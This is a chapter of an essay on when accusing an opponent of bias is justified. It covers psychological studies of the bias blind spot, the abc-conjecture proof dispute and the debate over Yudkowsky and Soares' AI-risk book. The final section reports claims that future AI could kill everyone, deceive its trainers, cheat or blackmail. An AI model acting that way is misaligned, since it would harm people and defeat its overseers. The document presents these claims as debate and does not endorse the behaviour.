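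### Arguments and testimony

Motives matter when someone asks to be believed about something the listener can't check. If Ben tells Ana that an experimenter who checks his data five times will report a false effect more often than he should, she can do the calculation herself, and Ben's motives don't affect the result. But if he tells her that most of his results have replicated, including several he never published, she has only his word. How much she should trust it depends on how likely he would be to say this if it weren't true.

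An invented example shows how much difference a motive can make. Ana can't judge whether an experimental method is sound, so she starts with even odds and asks two colleagues. The first has no stake in the answer. He approves of 80 percent of sound methods and 20 percent of unsound ones. The second uses the method in his own work. There is a 95 percent chance he would approve of it if it were sound and a 60 percent chance if it weren't.

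| What the colleague says | Colleague with no stake | Colleague who uses the method |
|---|---|---|
| "It is sound" | 80 percent likely to be sound | 61 percent likely to be sound |
| "It is unsound" | 80 percent likely to be unsound | 89 percent likely to be unsound |

The second colleague's approval is weaker evidence, but it still raises the probability that the method is sound. If he approved of every method he used, his approval would leave Ana at even odds. It would count against the method only if he were more likely to approve of unsound methods than sound ones, which would be a strange assumption about anyone. His criticism is stronger evidence than the neutral colleague's because he had a reason not to make it. So if Ben ever concedes part of Ana's objection, his motive is a reason to take the concession more seriously.

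The inference "he is biased, so he is wrong" is therefore a mistake even when he is biased. The philosopher Nick Byrd names this mistake in *The Bias Fallacy*. A reader replied that people who say this usually mean that a source has been wrong many times and is probably wrong again. Byrd accepts that this would be a legitimate argument about probabilities, but doubts that most people intend it. He also argues that a bias need not make error more likely, since a scientist studying smoking and cancer is "biased" towards relevant evidence and ignores people's favourite colours. But this stretches the word "biased", because nobody who accuses Ben of bias means that he attends to relevant evidence.

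Arguments and testimony are often mixed together. Each step of Ben's argument may be correct, but he may have left out the studies that went badly for him, and Ana can't find that omission by checking his steps. His motive gives her a reason to look for what is missing, but she still has to find it before she can say that his argument fails.

### Ballantyne's four strategies

Nathan Ballantyne, whose clarity conditions described Ana's position, also examines when people may discount what an opponent tells them. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), he uses "debunking" for reasoning from the premise that someone is biased about a proposition to the conclusion that we have reason to put less confidence in what that person reports about it. He takes bias to be a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on the matter. A biased person may still be right on a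 given occasion, and people can be unreliable for reasons other than bias.

The conclusion follows fairly easily from the premise. Ballantyne asks how anyone could know that the premise is true, and he describes four strategies for establishing it.

He calls the crudest one dogmatic dismissal:

1. My view is correct.
2. If my view is correct, my opponent is mistaken.
3. His mistake is not due to missing evidence, lack of ability or a momentary slip.
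4. A mistake with none of those causes is probably due to bias.

Ana could argue that Ben is intelligent, has heard the objection and still disagrees, so he must be biased. But Ben could make the same argument about Ana. Anyone could use it against any opponent, including one who knows far more, and would never have to change their mind because of a disagreement.

The philosopher David Christensen has a rule that excludes such reasoning. He holds that when someone about as well informed and capable as you disagrees with you, you should become substantially less confident, unless you have an independent reason to discount that person's opinion. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the reasoning that led you to your own view. Under this rule, you can't discount someone's opinion about p values just because you think he is wrong about them.

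The believer in the earlier worked example met this requirement, and would have broken it only by discounting the same objection a second time.

Some philosophers think Christensen asks too much. If Ana has checked a calculation five times, she would throw away good evidence by setting it aside whenever someone got a different answer. Michael Bergmann, whom Ballantyne cites, thinks that a person who can explain why an equally capable opponent went wrong may rationally keep their own view. Even so, Ana's calculation is evidence only that Ben made a mistake. She would need other evidence to show that bias caused it.

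### When the evidence leaves no room for doubt

Ballantyne's next strategy starts from the evidence:

1. This body of evidence rationally compels a particular view.
2. My opponent has the evidence and doesn't hold that view.
3. Bias is the best explanation of why he doesn't.

Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who considers the Flat Earth Society. Some of its members are clever, apparently sincere and familiar with the photographs from space, and van Inwagen concludes that they are "intellectually perverse". Ballantyne thinks the strategy works against them and against industry-funded scientists who deny well-established facts about the climate.

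The third premise needs some care even in the Flat Earth case. A member who believes that space agencies fake their photographs has seen the pictures but doesn't regard them as evidence about the earth. His beliefs about space agencies may be absurd, but they could explain his opinion even if he has no wish for the earth to be flat, in which case his resistance would be prior-driven rather than motivated. The difference matters to someone trying to change his mind, though not to someone who only wants to know whether to trust him on geography.

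The strategy rarely helps in disputes that people care about, because the evidence is rarely one-sided enough. Ana could use it if Ben denied that 299 divided by 4,096 is about 0.073. She can't use it to show that he is biased about whether p values are good evidence, since specialists who know all the arguments still disagree. She would also have to know that Ben is able to see the force of the evidence. If he lacks the idea of evidence as a comparison between hypotheses, he can read her argument without being able to see its force, and the second premise is false.

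### Attributing a biasing factor

A more promising strategy looks for something about the person that would bias almost anybody. Ballantyne takes his example from Christensen. At a contest for high-school musicians, you think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own opinion of the performances, because parents are poor judges of their children's playing whoever played better. The reasoning has three premises:

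1. A certain factor tends to bias judgments on this question.
2. The factor is present in my opponent's case.
3. I know of nothing in his case that would counteract it.

Ballantyne calls something that counteracts a bias an "enlightening factor". If Aksel's father judges music contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students, you can no longer assume that he is biased. Since people can satisfy the third premise by never looking for enlightening factors, Ballantyne suggests adding a fourth, that one has searched adequately for them.

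Good evidence supports the first premise in some cases. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said. A person can therefore sincerely deny a conflict of interest and still be affected by it.

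Ben has a stake too, since several of his papers depend on p values. But Ana knows less about how such a stake affects a psychologist's opinion of a statistical method than everyone knows about how being a father affects someone's opinion at a music contest. Ben's fifteen years of experience gave him the stake but also taught him how the method performs in practice, so they may both bias and enlighten him. And if Ana teaches Bayesian statistics, she has a stake as well. Ballantyne warns that the strategy backfires when both sides have the biasing factor, because it gives the user equal reason to distrust herself.

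People also tend to be bad at collecting evidence about others, because they explain what someone does by his character and overlook his situation. Ballantyne gives the example of a cyclist who crashes. Onlookers think he is reckless, but he may be a good rider who was late for an appointment and took a corner too fast. Similarly, Ana may take Ben's curt reply as defensiveness when he had a lecture in ten minutes.

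### Claiming to know oneself better

The remaining strategy doesn't depend on any particular fact about the opponent. I reason that one of us has made a mistake because of bias, that I am not biased, and that the mistake must therefore be his. Ballantyne calls this the self-exculpating strategy and finds it in the philosopher Richard Fumerton. Fumerton admitted that he risked sounding like "a bit of a jerk", but wrote that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and can therefore partly discount their disagreement.

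Something like it may also lie behind Hilary Putnam's explanation of his disagreement with Robert Nozick. The two philosophers discussed politics at length, patiently and with open minds, and never agreed. In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam concluded that a "complex of emotions and judgments" kept Nozick from perceiving certain things about politics. Putnam didn't have compelling evidence for his own political views, and he didn't point to something like fatherhood that an outsider could have noticed without taking sides. His evidence that Nozick lacked a kind of sensitivity seems to have been mainly that Nozick failed to see what Putnam saw, and Christensen's rule would exclude that evidence. To blame Nozick's emotions, Putnam also had to assume that his own had not misled him, and Nozick could have made the same assumption.

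Ana would be doing this if she examined her own motives, found only an interest in good statistics, and concluded that Ben must be the biased one. Her reasoning would be weak because introspection is a poor way to detect bias, and because they could disagree without either of them being biased.

Ballantyne compares her to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen at that height impairs people's reasoning without their noticing, so the pilot can't rely on her fuel calculation still seeming right and needs an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators studied the condition by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. During one test, onlookers saw that the two men inside were blue and could hardly stand, so they let air back in, and one of the men indignantly wrote, "some bastard has turned tap."

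### Naive realism and the bias blind spot

Psychological research on how people decide who is biased makes the self-exculpating strategy look worse. One starting point is naive realism, the assumption that I see the world more or less as it is and that other reasonable people will see it the same way. If someone disagrees, I first suspect that he doesn't know the facts. If he turns out to know them, I conclude that something is distorting his view. A critic who overestimates what a reader knows comes to suspect the reader's motives in roughly this way.

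Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), tested whether people see less bias in themselves than in others. They gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at an average of 5.31 and that of the average American at 6.75. Since Stanford students might think they reason better than most Americans, the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. Seventy-six travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than other travellers there.

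In another study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. Seventy-nine rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and the researchers asked how an accurate and objective measure would rate them. Only 24 percent of the 79 said it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, and 13 percent thought they had been too modest. Some of these students really were better than average, so not everyone who stood by a favourable rating was mistaken, but too many stood by one for all of them to be right.

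The last study resembles a quarrel more closely. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that he had done well and the other that he had done badly, then asked both how valid the test was. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid. After reading about this tendency and seeing each other's ratings, the students in those pairs said that their partner's score had influenced his opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57).

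Most of that difference came from the students who had done well. They rated their partner's bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67, while those who had done badly gave almost equal ratings, 3.60 and 3.40. People seem to see bias more easily in someone who rejects an unwelcome result than in someone who accepts a welcome one. Ben will look biased to Ana because he is rejecting a criticism. If she accepts every criticism of p values she reads, she will look less biased, perhaps even to a bystander, although the same kind of motive could be influencing her.

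### How well the blind spot has held up

The original samples were small, but larger studies have replicated the main result. In the largest of several preregistered replications, 621 Americans rated their own susceptibility to bias 1.8 points below that of the average American on the same nine-point scale. The 2002 study had found no such gap for shortcomings that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination, and took this as a sign that the blind spot arises because people have trouble noticing their own biases. The larger sample did show a gap for these shortcomings, but at about 0.7 points it was much smaller than the gap for biases, so the explanation may be partly right.

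Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the effect again in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their own bias at 4.20 on a seven-point scale and the average respondent's at 4.73. But Mandel and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question produces some of the effect. It tells participants that people tend to show a certain bias, which suggests a high rating for the average person but leaves participants freer to give themselves a low one. Consistent with this, ratings of other people varied less than self-ratings, and about three quarters of participants rated other people above the midpoint of the scale.

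This criticism applies less to the pairs of students, who judged a particular person and could see his score and opinion. But it does mean the size of the gap in surveys is a poor guide to how unfair people are in real disputes.

The same experiments tested whether people who see themselves as less biased are right. Participants with higher scores on a test of reasoning ability had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments). But for five of the six biases, participants with a larger blind spot for the bias did not show less of it on an actual task. Ana's impression that she is the more objective person in the dispute is therefore poor evidence that she is, even if she is good at statistics.

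Knowing about a bias may not help much either. *I AM Being Fair* describes three studies of conflicts between people, in which participants thought that their own view was fair and that those who disagreed were biased. In the last study, the researchers told participants that liking one of the parties can distort judgment and asked them to correct for it, but they failed to do so. People are often advised to consider the opposite of what they believe, but Ballantyne cites a warning from psychologists that those who try hard to do this and find it difficult may become more convinced that they were right.

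These results concern people in general, so they don't show that Ana is wrong about Ben. Some people who think they are the less biased party are correct, but Ana needs evidence besides her own impression to tell whether she is one of them.

### How seeing bias makes a dispute worse

An unspoken suspicion can still change how people behave. Kennedy and Pronin, in *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), argue that people who disagree see each other as biased, so they act in ways that escalate the conflict, and that those actions make each side look more biased to the other.

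In one experiment, students read a mock interview with a university president about affirmative action. In another, they read two fictitious students' opinions of a proposed grading policy. Princeton University's *Taking a deeper look at how people relate to each other* reports that the more the students disagreed with an opinion, the more bias they saw in the person expressing it. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* adds that the researchers varied how extreme the president's position was, but this had no significant effect on how biased the students thought he was.

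The researchers then asked people how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Some read a psychological profile that described the senator as prone to bias, and others read one that described the senator as objective. Nearly everyone preferred cooperative approaches, such as listening to each point, but those who thought the senator was biased leaned more towards competitive ones, such as attacking the senator's credibility. Finally, people saw an opponent who behaved competitively as more biased than one who cooperated, and were more inclined to respond aggressively.

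Seeing more bias in people who disagree more isn't necessarily irrational, as the believer in the earlier example showed. The senator experiment is more useful for Ana because the researchers chose which profile each person read, so the description of the senator must have caused the difference in approach. However, participants only said what they would do about a politician, and they may treat a colleague they will see again differently.

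If the pattern carries over, Ana's suspicion could produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. She decides that Ben is protecting his papers, so she stops explaining and questions his credibility in her next message. He replies angrily and refuses to discuss the coin example, which he might have been glad to discuss a week earlier. She takes his refusal as a further sign of motivated resistance.

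### The case against accusing people of bias

In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that accusations of bias are usually unproductive, partly because they are too easy to make. A supporter of colonising the moon can be accused of having read too much science fiction, and an opponent can be accused of disliking technology. Alexander notes that he belongs to some groups known for leaning conservative and others known for leaning liberal, so both sides could dismiss whatever he says. If a critic can find a bias behind any opinion, she learns very little by finding one behind Ben's.

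People also notice the biases that work against their side. In a study Alexander cites, pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers watched a video that the experimenters had tried to make neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other side.

It isn't always clear who the biased party is, either. A teacher has more at stake than a plumber in a debate about cutting teachers' pay, but she also knows more about teaching. Alexander's most extreme case is a debate between King Edward and a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew is far more affected by the decision, but it would be grotesque to discount his opinion for that reason. Alexander has no general rule for when being affected makes someone less trustworthy and when it makes him better informed. He suspects that people choose whichever suits their side. Those two cases are partly about what people want. Ben's dispute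 with Ana is mostly not, which removes some of this difficulty, but Ben still has both the larger stake and the longer experience.

Finally, the accused person can do little in response to the accusation. Alexander imagines someone asking whether he holds an opinion only because of the social environment he grew up in. He examines his thinking, and the opinion still seems right. He could drop it anyway, keep it and feel guilty, or accuse the other person of something similar, but none of these is an improvement.

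An accusation can also make it harder for someone to change his mind. If Ben gives up p values after Ana has said that he was protecting his papers, he appears to admit that she was right about his motive too. And if Ana has the better evidence, as she must think she does, she could present it instead of discussing his motives.

### The case for being able to name motives

Some participants in online technical communities reply that a rule against discussing motives has a drawback, because motivated errors are correlated. Honest mistakes tend to cancel out when many people examine a question, since they go in different directions. People who want the same thing tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't help.

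Suppose nine referees each approve a method, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and the editor started with even odds, the odds that the method is sound are (0.7 / 0.3)^9, or about 2,050 to 1. If they all approved because they all depend on the method, and would all have been right or wrong together, their nine approvals count as one, and the odds are only 7 to 3. An editor who isn't allowed to ask what the referees have in common can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Communities may be especially bad at asking this about themselves. They can treat an overoptimistic claim as an error when an outsider makes it but as enthusiasm when a member does, and regard anyone who objects as a nuisance.

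This is a good argument for tracking what a group wants, but a weaker one for accusing a particular person. The editor can find out that all nine referees depend on the method without deciding whether any of them reasoned badly. Errors can also be correlated without a motive, as when all nine learned statistics from the same textbook, and the editor would correct the odds in the same way. Knowing of a motive also helps the editor predict the direction of the error, and gives a reason to expect that more referees of the same kind won't fix it.

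There is also disagreement about how well anyone can tell a motivated error from an honest mistake, since people are good at deceiving themselves. Treating the two differently protects people who admit honest mistakes, but it also rewards those who hide their motives from themselves, because they can sincerely deny having any.

### Attributions that help

Alexander allows several exceptions to his advice. Pointing out a bias can help if it gives people surprising information, for example that the company selling a drug also ran the study showing that it works. It can also help if someone can measure the bias, as with a survey showing that 90 percent of the researchers in a field belong to one party, or if a less biased source is available, such as a laboratory with no links to drug companies. A trusted friend can raise the matter in private. Alexander thinks it is best for people to look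 for their own biases. He thinks he may be biased against communism because many communists he met treated him badly, so he reads communist books and looks for good communist arguments. A reader of his post suggested pairing any accusation with a specific source that the accused person may have missed, which at least gives that person something to act on.

These exceptions suggest when Ana could usefully mention Ben's motives. Suppose she has already answered his point about misleading experimenters, but he has also claimed that the choice between their methods makes no practical difference in his field, which she can't check by reasoning alone. She might say, "Three of your papers have p values just under 0.05, so you have more to lose than most people if it does make a difference. I teach a Bayesian course, so I have something to gain. Could we ask someone else to reanalyse a sample of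 papers without knowing who wrote them?"

Her remark is specific because it connects one stake with one claim, whereas "You are invested in the old methods" would apply to nearly every psychologist and to everything Ben says. She also applies the same standard to herself and proposes that neither of them do the analysis. Ballantyne recommends something similar, citing the academic practice of recusal, in which an editor or dean with a conflict of interest leaves the decision to others. He admits that he doesn't know how to extend it to intellectual life in general, and most disputes have no editor who can enforce it.

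Ana and Ben can also check the claim if they agree beforehand on which papers to include, which hypotheses to compare and how large a difference would matter. The reanalysis would test Ben's claim rather than his motive for making it. He was wrong, possibly through an honest mistake, if the methods often disagree, and right if they rarely do, even if he badly wanted to be. Ana probably couldn't have proved the motive anyway, because wishes and prior beliefs so often predict the same behaviour.

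She answered his argument before mentioning his papers, as Lewis recommended. That order isn't always practical, because nobody can check every claim. A doctor with time to read only five of twenty drug studies may reasonably leave the manufacturers' own studies until last. She is then deciding what to read first and how far to rely on what she hasn't checked. But before she tells a colleague that one of the unread studies is wrong, she needs to have found something wrong with it.

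## Two technical disputes in which each side doubted the other's understanding

Ana and Ben can settle much of their quarrel with twelve coin tosses. Specialists in larger disputes may argue for years, partly about who has failed to understand whom. They have done so about Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and about whether advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

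### A proof that few people could follow

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b that have no common factor, and their sum c. Let d be the product of all the prime numbers that divide a, b or c, with each prime used only once. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, which is larger than 9. Usually d is larger than c, but there are exceptions. In 3 + 125 = 128, 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so the primes are again 2, 3 and 5, and d is only 30.

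The conjecture limits these exceptions. As O'Neil (2012) puts it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, for every ε greater than zero, only finitely many such sums satisfy

c > d^(1 + ε)

The sum 3 + 125 = 128 is one of the exceptions when ε is 0.1, because 30^1.1 is about 42, but not when ε is 0.5, because 30^1.5 is about 164. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), the problem dates from 1985, and the mathematician Dorian Goldfeld once called it the most important unsolved problem in its field.

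In August 2012 Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. The papers relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed largely by himself and which had its own vocabulary. Other number theorists tried to read them and mostly got stuck. In November O'Neil argued that nobody had a proof yet, because someone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and they have no duty to work out what he means.

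### The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The argument soon centred on one step in the third paper. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified version of the idea behind it. The height of a whole number is the logarithm of its size, so raising a number to the power N multiplies its height by N. Mochizuki wants to limit the height h of an elliptic curve, a kind of curve that number theorists can construct from a and b, because this would also limit c. He aims to show that N times the height is no more than the height itself plus a small error e:

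N × h ≤ h + e

Subtracting h from both sides and dividing by N − 1 gives h ≤ e / (N − 1). For example, if N is 5 and e is 8, h is at most 2.

Multiplying a number by 5 normally changes it a lot, so this inequality needs special justification. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and connects them by raising numbers to the power N. This preserves multiplication, since (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but not addition, since (2 + 3)² is 25 while 2² + 3² is 13. The two copies therefore share only part of their structure. Theorem 3.11 describes how to reconstruct enough of both copies from what they share, and Corollary 3.12 uses this to compare the heights.

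In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* (鹭羽, 2026) describes a week of intense debate. Scholze and Stix left unconvinced and argued in a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, that Corollary 3.12 does not follow.

Roughly, Scholze and Stix objected that the two copies measure height on different scales. A metre is 100 centimetres, but that doesn't make 1 equal to 100. If Mochizuki converts consistently between the scales, N reappears as a conversion factor and he learns nothing about h. If he makes the slack e large enough to ignore the conversion, e grows to about (N − 1) × h, and his conclusion becomes h ≤ h. They thought no small change could repair this.

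Scholze and Stix reached this conclusion by simplifying the theory. Mochizuki uses labels to keep many copies of the same objects apart, and they treated some of these copies as one because they could not see what the labels contributed. Mochizuki replied that the labels were essential and that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory. In effect, he judged that they had failed the restatement test.

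Mochizuki's verdict alone doesn't settle who was right. But if the labels matter, he should be able to show where keeping them changes the calculation. Joshi (2024), in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, says that neither Mochizuki nor the experts around him could give satisfactory answers or examples, and that mathematicians widely accepted the report for this reason. Joshi himself thinks anyone who rejects the proof should first understand its ideas completely, which is a demanding standard for an argument that may fail at one identifiable step.

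### What Mochizuki said about his critics

Mochizuki notes in *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory* that his institute's journal, *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, accepted the four papers on February 5, 2020. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. The papers appeared in 2021, and Scholze repeated the objection in a published review. Few mathematicians seem to have changed their minds. Outsiders can usually take publication as a sign that competent readers have checked a proof, but in this case they already knew that such readers disagreed about it.

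Mochizuki has attributed the continuing rejection of his work partly to his critics' lack of understanding and partly to social pressures. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) has a long section on mathematical misunderstandings. Other headings contrast professional training with "hallucinations" like those of ChatGPT, and mathematical truth with social and political dynamics.

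His 2026 report describes the impasse as a set of vicious cycles. Researchers who know IUT tell an outsider that the supposedly difficult part is logically simple. The outsider takes this as an insult to his intelligence, or can't believe that the abc inequality could follow from something so simple. He wants a clear summary before he spends months on the papers, but the researchers say he can't properly understand the logic until he has studied them. He won't study them without more confidence in the proof.

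Mochizuki also tried to explain IUT to mathematicians who knew little about it but were friendly and willing to work. He found the same cycles and the same feeling of hopelessness. So an outsider doesn't need to be hostile to get stuck. Conceptual distance, unclear writing or a gap in the proof could each explain this. His experience counts against the idea that resistance is mainly a matter of motives, although Mochizuki does not draw this conclusion.

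IUT depends on thinking of mathematics in terms of algorithms that construct one kind of object from another. He also thinks that unfamiliarity with this point of view has been a substantial obstacle for many outsiders. Someone could teach them this concept and then see whether the objection to Corollary 3.12 remains.

### Attempts to mediate

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, has tried to build a theory that gives Mochizuki's idea a firmer basis. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he agrees with Mochizuki that distinct versions of arithmetic exist, but finds that an earlier theorem of Mochizuki's doesn't supply a way to exhibit them. He says that his own theory does and that it includes IUT as a special case. In *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (2025), he gives newcomers a reading list that starts with established mathematics,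 including the proof of a geometric analogue of a closely related conjecture. Such a list can reduce conceptual distance because readers can check their understanding on results that nobody disputes. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepted Joshi's account, so his effort to explain the theory added another position to the dispute.

Project LANA, at ZEN University in Japan, has taken another approach. It began preparations in 2023 and aims to express IUT in Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check step by step. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had earlier written a popular book presenting IUT favourably, so there is little reason to suspect the project's members of wanting to dismiss the theory.

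In July 2026 the project published an interim report. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still find the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 unclear. The papers don't explain clearly why two calculations of the same quantity should be "tautologically equivalent", or how to identify one of an algorithm's several possible outputs with the input data. The project has not decided whether the proof has a gap or its members don't yet understand the theory deeply enough.

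The members of Project LANA had time, expertise and access to Mochizuki, and many of them got stuck at the same step as Scholze and Stix. This is the most informative evidence in the dispute about who failed to understand whom, because it makes hostility and haste poor explanations of the difficulty. Those who got stuck may still be missing a concept, but if so, years of sympathetic study did not supply it. The project also left the discussion open by identifying the sentences that need explaining without blaming anyone for not understanding them.

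### What a computer-checked proof can settle

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Reputation and fatigue don't affect the result, which is why Mochizuki hopes Lean will help him. He sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate his argument in a precise form that others can't misread.

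His group has so far written what he calls skeletal code for the last part of the step to Corollary 3.12. He considers the code a success among people who already know the theory's basic set-up, but says it needs more detail before he can release it. How much such code proves depends on what it assumes. Lean would confirm that if N × h ≤ h + e, then h ≤ e / (N − 1), and Scholze and Stix would agree. They dispute the first inequality, so code that assumed it, perhaps inside a definition, would not resolve the dispute.

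People must also judge whether the definitions in the code match those in the papers. If someone formalised the version of IUT that Scholze and Stix discussed and showed that it yields nothing, Mochizuki could again say that it isn't his theory. If his own group produced a complete proof, critics could accept the abc conjecture but doubt that the 2012 papers contained the argument. If Project LANA gave up, that wouldn't show the proof was wrong, since the project might have lacked time or the right idea.

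Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that readers should check AI-written Lean code before relying on it. One obvious thing to look for is the word "sorry", which makes Lean temporarily accept a statement without a proof.

Mathematicians can agree on a proof quickly when its code is complete. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The formal version runs to 17 million lines, according to ITmedia NEWS's *Anthropicの数学者、「Claude」と共同で「リーマン予想」を証明したと主張* (2026). Nobody can read that much, but the Lean community tested it and declared it correct, within a day according to Raw Story. Mathematicians did not first have to decide whether Alpöge was trustworthy or whether they themselves had the right concepts.

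On December 7, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had also proved the abc conjecture, again with Claude. By the next day they had released precise Lean statements of this and other results, with "sorry" in place of the proofs, and said that the proofs would follow soon. A complete, checked proof would establish the conjecture, but it wouldn't vindicate Mochizuki or show that his critics had understood him, because the conjecture can be true whether or not Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

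### A book that expected resistance

No computer program can check the disputed step in the argument over AI risk. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such systems, once they are more powerful than people, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

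Yudkowsky and Soares write that a future full of flourishing people isn't the most efficient way to fulfil strange alien purposes, so an AI with such purposes wouldn't create one. They say they could end the chapter there, but that people often find this "bitter pill" hard to swallow. *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?* (enfascination, 2025) objected to that remark on LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky has long been influential. enfascination took the remark to dismiss disagreement, or failure to understand, as emotional avoidance, and argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares regard the claim as obvious, they should present it as an assumption and ask readers to judge the rest of the book on that basis.

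The commenter Cole Wyeth replied that no rule forbids pointing out that someone may be biased. Wyeth thought it was honest of Yudkowsky and Soares to say that they expected motivated disagreement, and noted that they later give more detailed arguments. enfascination answered that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to expect only motivated disagreement, and that real honesty would include admitting that they might be biased too. Wyeth said that one can't always assume other people are equally rational, and asked which strong argument the book had failed to address. enfascination left that question for another discussion, and was still at least as worried that the community treated dismissive assumptions of bad faith as a way to find the truth.

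Both sides had a point. Yudkowsky and Soares kept arguing after they mentioned the bitter pill, so they did not use a motive in place of an argument. But a book's authors know very little about why a particular reader is unconvinced. A reader who has found a real weakness will see himself described as someone who can't face the truth, based on nothing he has said or written.

Another commenter, Archimedes, said it is almost true by definition that human flourishing isn't the most efficient way to achieve an alien purpose, but that an AI might pursue its purpose in a way that left room for people, even if this was slightly less efficient. To rule that out, Archimedes said, the book relies on a further argument that human flourishing is a small target, which we are very unlikely to hit without much better understanding and control of AI.

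So the quoted passage sketches an argument but leaves out a step, and a reader could reasonably be unconvinced by it without disliking the conclusion. Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay on inferential distance describes speakers who skip steps and then think their listeners are stubborn. A reader who doesn't accept the passage may need to see the rest of the argument before anyone can learn much from his reaction.

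### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would like ice cream. They argue that knowing what an AI was trained to do similarly won't let developers predict what it will want. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Training, they say, directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so it is more like a child's upbringing. People raised in a culture that condemns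 lending at interest predictably tend to condemn it too.

They also dispute the claim that developers have only one chance to get a powerful AI right. They expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They think developers would therefore have time to notice problems and fix them.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object to the book's evidence. Its chapter on why training goes wrong contains long fictional passages and, they say, almost no research on existing systems. An online appendix lists cases of AI models cheating, blackmailing and praising Hitler, but they regard these as human kinds of misbehaviour rather than signs of alien preferences. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science, because they can't see what would count against the theory if an AI's bad behaviour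 confirms it and good behaviour may only be pretence.

Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this was a demand for the wrong kind of evidence. One argued that certain dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from today's models would be weak evidence against them. If someone can describe how a model could deceive its trainers, that is a reason for concern before any model does so. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. This reader wished Barnett and colleagues had strengthened the argument before attacking it.

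Conceptual distance here includes a difference in standards. Barnett and colleagues want a theory to make testable predictions about existing systems before they trust it about future ones. Their critics think a chain of reasoning can justify concern before such tests are possible. Explaining the evolution analogy again won't resolve this, just as repeating Ana's arithmetic wouldn't persuade Armitage. But the two standards overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares could say which findings from the next few generations of models would make them less worried, and Barnett and colleagues could say which would make them more worried.

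Each side could easily attribute motives to the other. Mechanize's founders would lose money and standing if the public came to agree with the book. Yudkowsky has warned about AI for more than twenty years and would have to give up his main argument if Barnett and colleagues were right. Barnett and colleagues come close to alleging a motive in one heading, where they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of using unfalsifiable theories "to mask their lack of evidence", since masking implies intention. But they also caution against dismissing the two men as religious leaders, and most of their essay answers arguments. Neither side's motives determine whether training is more like evolution or upbringing.

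### Why AI experts disagree

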